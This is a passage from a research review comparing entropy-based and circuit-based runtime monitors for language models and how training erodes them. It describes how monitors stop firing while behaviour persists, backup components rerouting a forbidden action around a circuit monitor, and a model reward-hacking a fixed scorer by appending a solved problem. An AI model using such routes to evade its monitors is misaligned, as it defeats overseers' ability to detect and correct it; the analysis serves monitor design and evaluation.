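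*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that research on internals takes extra resources but has to compete on the same metrics as other methods, so the field keeps whatever work scores well, whether or not it explains anything. This is a fair worry about how a field chooses its projects. For a runtime monitor, though, it seems right to compare against the adequate method that uses the fewest resources, provided that the comparison also gives credit for explaining misses and false alarms. The 2025 comparisons mostly measured detection.

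### Cheaper labels for graphs

Circuit work is taking less effort, which could eventually weaken the case for simpler tools. To understand an attribution graph, a researcher has to sort its features into groups with a common meaning, such as "Texas" or "capital cities". This can take one to two hours.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to annotate the graphs. The model first describes each feature from texts that activate it. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

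To compare the automatic groups with the human groups in 15 annotated graphs, the researchers asked a language model to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given group. It succeeded 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size; guessing would give 10%. Such scores need caution, because a group can have a clear description without doing anything in the model's computation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoder features from networks with random weights often scored about as well on automated measures as features from trained ones.

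Patel and colleagues have stronger evidence from questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model can answer by first recalling Texas. Their method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 such questions. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and doubling their activity made it more likely. But on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew.

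These savings apply to labelling, not to building the graph or training the transcoders behind it. Each graph also explains only one token. At 5 cents per graph, labelling a graph for every token of a 500-token reply would cost $25. If a monitor flagged 500 exchanges in a million, labelling one graph for each would also cost $25, or about $300 for the denser graphs. Automatic annotation could therefore help people investigate alarms well before it made using circuits to raise them affordable. These results all come from Gemma 2 2B, and a much larger model might produce graphs that are harder to label.

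### Reading the neurons directly

Researchers built transcoders and autoencoders because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. If neurons are readable after all, an analyst could study them directly, without training a substitute network or accepting its approximation error.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly readable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, using a different model and weaker tools. Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job.

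Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in this research, and the company discussed buying or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from another Qwen model, which groups neurons into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easier test than monitoring for misuse, which would require separating an attacker's request from a defender's.

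The sparsity figure looks less encouraging across a range of models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed, which is what anyone trying to follow a computation has to deal with, grew about twentyfold.

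The choice of text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in new situations. Neuron descriptions that are clear on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to describe, yet an alarm based on it couldn't distinguish text about hacking from text about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model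 get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so circuits made of readable neurons aren't necessarily small.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* contains the most direct test for monitoring. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text without labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Neurons could be more useful for detecting a new kind of misuse, before anyone has collected enough examples to train a classifier.

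## What training does to the signals

Researchers tested most of these monitors on fixed models, but developers keep training their models, and every update changes the probabilities and activations that a monitor reads. Some updates shift a signal by accident, as when a model rewarded for right answers also becomes more confident. Other training rewards the signal itself, and the model may then learn to produce the signal even when the property it used to indicate is absent.

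### Why learning to reason lowers entropy

To improve a model's reasoning, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the correct solutions more likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives each solution an advantage by comparing its reward with those of the others in its group:

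$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

Entropy falls, even though nothing in this formula rewards confidence, because a capable model already tends to give the right answer the highest probability. Suppose it gives "12" a probability of 80% and "15" 20%, and "12" is correct. An update that raises the 80% to 90% lowers the entropy from 0.72 to 0.47 bits. If "15" were correct and the update lowered the 80% to 70%, entropy would rise to 0.88 bits.

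Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. For a simplified model in which training can adjust each option's score separately, the change in entropy after one update of size $\eta$ is about

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\, A(a)\big),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of option $a$ and $A(a)$ is its advantage. In their experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, so entropy kept falling.

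They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Performance $R$ and entropy $H$ followed a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. If $a$ were 0.2 and $b$ were 0.7, performance would rise from 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats to 48% at 0.1 nats, with a maximum of 50% at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model trades entropy for performance.

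The curve describes training in which nobody controls entropy, but models can improve while keeping more of it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, added a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. The model's score on a mathematics competition still rose, and ended higher than without the extra reward. Cui and colleagues proposed restraining updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running this method in the verl training software, reports that it kept entropy more than ten times higher than in an ordinary run whose entropy had levelled off. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.6, against 38.6 with ordinary training.

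Even a minor setting can change whether training raises or lowers entropy. GRPO clips each update to limit how far it can change a token's probability. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy stopped collapsing and rose. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, clipping changes entropy even when the rewards are random. An operator who doesn't know the training recipe can't predict whether the next version of a model will have higher or lower entropy.

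### A fixed threshold on a moving scale

Suppose a monitor flags any answer with an average entropy above 1 bit. The table shows ten answers before and after a training update that halves the entropy of each.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropies of right answers | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Entropies of wrong answers | 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 | 0.35, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.9 |
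| Wrong answers above 1 bit | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Right answers above 1 bit | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong answers among the five highest | 4 | 4 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The monitor now flags nothing, although the answers' ranking by entropy is unchanged. If the update had doubled the entropies instead, the monitor would have flagged all five wrong answers and three of the right ones. A paper that reported only AUROC would show no change in either case.

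A rule that flags the highest-scoring half of recent answers would still work after both updates. But it always raises the same number of alarms, so if the new model makes half as many mistakes, more of those alarms will be false.

Ranking also fails when the shift is uneven. Jin and colleagues trained on mathematics and measured entropy over the prompt tokens. It fell on all kinds of prompts, but faster on mathematical ones. If entropy over answers shifts the same way, a wrong sum that used to score 1.3 bits might now score 0.65, below a correct answer about history that still scores 0.8. An operator would then need a separate ranking for each subject.

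The trend features that Nikolenko and colleagues used to detect harmful prompts depend only on the direction of change, so halving every entropy value would not affect them. A training update could still affect them if it lowered entropy more at the end of a prompt than at the start.

It is less clear whether training preserves the ranking of right and wrong answers. Before training, the model in Jin and colleagues' study gave its correct responses higher probabilities than its incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap was smaller. The effect was stronger when the researchers pushed entropy down further and weaker when they held it up. This is a warning sign, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking. In the table above, the gap between the averages halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 bits, but AUROC stays the same.

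Lower entropy may help monitors that read a model's reasoning. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) planted hints in questions and had a second model judge from the written reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers that the second model identified, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly judged uninfluenced. During the first 300 steps of training, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09. The gains were associated with falling entropy, perhaps because the model settled into a narrower set of reasoning patterns. The same update could therefore disable an entropy alarm and make the model's reasoning easier to check, at least for a while.

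### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Checking a model's answers requires knowing the correct ones, which are expensive to collect, so several research groups tried rewarding the model for being confident instead. Their experiments show what happens to a confidence signal when training rewards it directly, although the groups weren't studying monitors.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a reward called self-certainty:

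$$r(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_i\big) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big).$$

Here $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the output, $V$ is the vocabulary, $p_i$ gives the model's probabilities at token $i$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The formula uses KL divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, and doesn't use the correct answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives one token 97% and the others 1% each gets a reward of 2.08 nats, while a model that gives each 25% gets 0.

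In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded low entropy instead:

$$r(o) = -\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} H(p_i).$$

Both rewards worked well at first. Self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on 500 mathematics problems from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on correct answers. On a programming test, which was not part of the training, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on correct answers lowered it to 8.5%. The entropy reward raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests from 24.9% to 42.9%, about as high as training with checked answers did. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled problem and about ten training steps. So little training probably brought out abilities the model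 already had rather than teaching it new mathematics.

The gains depend on the model being right when it is confident. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no improvement on Llama-3.1-8B, or on a task that required predicting an individual's values. They stopped each training run based on validation performance, so their final scores would not show a later decline.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three small Qwen models with self-certainty and two entropy rewards, continuing past the early gains. Performance generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, in some cases below its starting point. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B's answers changed on 496 of the mathematics problems.

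| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format | Wrong answer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 235 | 261 |

The row for step 40 can't be right as printed, since 261 well-formatted right answers can't be part of a total of 235.

The paper seems to have swapped its totals for right and wrong answers, since its breakdown by format adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong. On the corrected figures, the number of right answers barely changed in the first 20 steps and then fell by about a tenth. The early gain came from the model learning to put answers it could already find into a format the grader accepted.

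Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to overconfidence. Words that a model uses when reconsidering its reasoning, such as "but" and "wait", tend to have high entropy, so rewarding low entropy makes them rarer. In Qwen3-1.7B their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. A Qwen model already trained heavily on mathematics kept improving, which suggests that strong knowledge of the subject can delay or prevent the decline.

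### How the signal loses its meaning

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares many rewards of this kind and finds the same rise and fall in all of them. It argues that each reward sharpens the preferences the model started with. This helps on questions where the model already leans towards the right answer and hurts on the others.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 70 of them it gives the right answer a probability of 70%, and on the other 30 it gives the wrong answer a probability of 60%. If it samples its answers, it gets 61 right on average. A monitor that flags questions where the top answer has a probability below 65% catches all 30 on which the model prefers the wrong answer. Training then raises the probability of every preferred answer to 100%. The model now gets 70 right instead of 61, but its confidence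 is the same on every question. The monitor flags nothing, and no new threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5.

Sharpening each question separately would leave accuracy at 70, so it doesn't explain why a model might end up giving every question the same answer. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for a related reward, which favours whichever answer appears most often among several samples. In Ding's simplified model, the preference on problem $i$ is

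$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem and $v$ affects all of them, like a general liking for one answer. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ collects it from every problem. The more problems there are, the longer individual preferences take to settle, and the more time a small bias in $v$ has to grow. Collapse sets in above roughly

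$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where $\delta$ is the size of the initial bias and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts this number to about a quarter. The formula fits an earlier finding by He and colleagues, who saw stable training with 128 problems or fewer and collapse with 512 or more. In a small transformer, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the shared direction and brought it back by restoring it.

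This failure would disable semantic entropy, because after a complete collapse the samples agree on every question and the score is always 0. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Performance stayed stable when the researchers excluded wrong majority answers from training, so the collapse came mainly from training that reinforced the model's own mistakes.

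Training doesn't always make confidence less useful, however. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained with self-certainty became more confident overall, but its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, and did so better than the confidence of a model trained on correct answers. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which, like AUROC, compares pairs of right and wrong answers. Ranking this model's answers by confidence would therefore have worked even though a fixed threshold would have failed. The result comes from a run that had not collapsed, so it doesn't contradict the later decline in other studies.

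The same study also tested a reward from an unchanged copy of the original model instead of the model's own current confidence. Around step 100, the model learned to add an extra problem, already solved, to the end of its answer. This raised the score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. A separate monitor that stays fixed while developers train against its score is vulnerable to the same kind of exploitation.

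These experiments limit Mason and Anand's argument that, under standard training, a model can't adjust its entropy without affecting whether its answers are correct. Two ordinary training recipes gave similar accuracy but a tenfold difference in entropy, so the level of entropy is only loosely related to correctness. The ranking of answers by entropy may be more closely related to it, but directly rewarding confidence can break that relationship too.

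### Whether circuits hold up better

The argument for monitoring circuits is that they help cause the behaviour being monitored. Many changes to a model can lower its entropy without changing what it does. But if a behaviour depends on certain components, training can't turn them off without also stopping the behaviour. A monitor that reads those components should therefore keep working as long as the behaviour persists.

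This is a good argument if the behaviour has no other path, but models often have backup components. Suppose a monitored attention head contributes 4 to the score for a forbidden action, and the monitor raises an alarm above 2. Training reduces that contribution to 1, and a later head that used to add nothing now adds 3. The total is still 4, so the model acts as before, but the monitor no longer raises an alarm. This would be self-repair caused by training, not by an experiment. A monitor could also read the backups if researchers had found them all.

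Training might also build a path that did not exist when researchers mapped the circuit. Interventions on the old model can't rule this out, because they show only which components that model needed. In loosely parallel work by Ding, a bonus for varied answers suppressed the shared bias towards one answer, but in the small transformer the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered. That experiment had no circuit monitor, so it shows only that suppressing one bias doesn't remove the pressure that created it.

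Even if the behaviour stays in the same components, a monitor's reading can change. A monitor usually measures an activation along one direction, so its reading is the activation's length times the cosine of the angle between the two. If an activation of length 5 starts out aligned with the monitored direction and training turns it 60 degrees away, the reading falls from 5 to 2.5. Later layers can adapt to the new direction as training proceeds, so the behaviour need not change. The right threshold for a circuit monitor therefore drifts too.

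Researchers would have to check the circuit after every update and sometimes find it again. This takes far more work than resetting an entropy threshold, which needs only a sample of recent traffic. Some components, such as the neurons that regulate entropy, survive ordinary training, but that training did not reward changing them.

Circuits have one advantage over entropy after an update, because researchers can repeat the original interventions and see whether they still change the model's behaviour as predicted. If a swap that used to work 95% of the time now works 60%, the monitor needs attention. Even if the interventions still work, a variable that controls the answer may predict errors poorly, as Campos and colleagues found.

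The two kinds of monitor may also fail differently when training directly affects the signals they track. Training that rewards confidence lowers average entropy across all traffic, and an operator who tracks the average can see the drop. But when a circuit linked to misbehavior stops activating, the operator can't tell from the circuit alone whether the model has stopped misbehaving or now does so through a different mechanism.

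No experiment has put an entropy monitor and a circuit monitor under equal training pressure, so the claim that circuits resist training better is plausible but untested. The confidence experiments tested only one side, and the circuit studies described here did not train models against their monitors. Researchers have shown that training can make probes miss what they were built to detect, and circuit monitors may have the same weakness because they read the same activations. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model that have the same unwanted behaviour, penalise each copy for setting off a different monitor, and continue until both had lost the same amount of ability on other tasks. Researchers would then count how often each copy still misbehaved without setting off its monitor.
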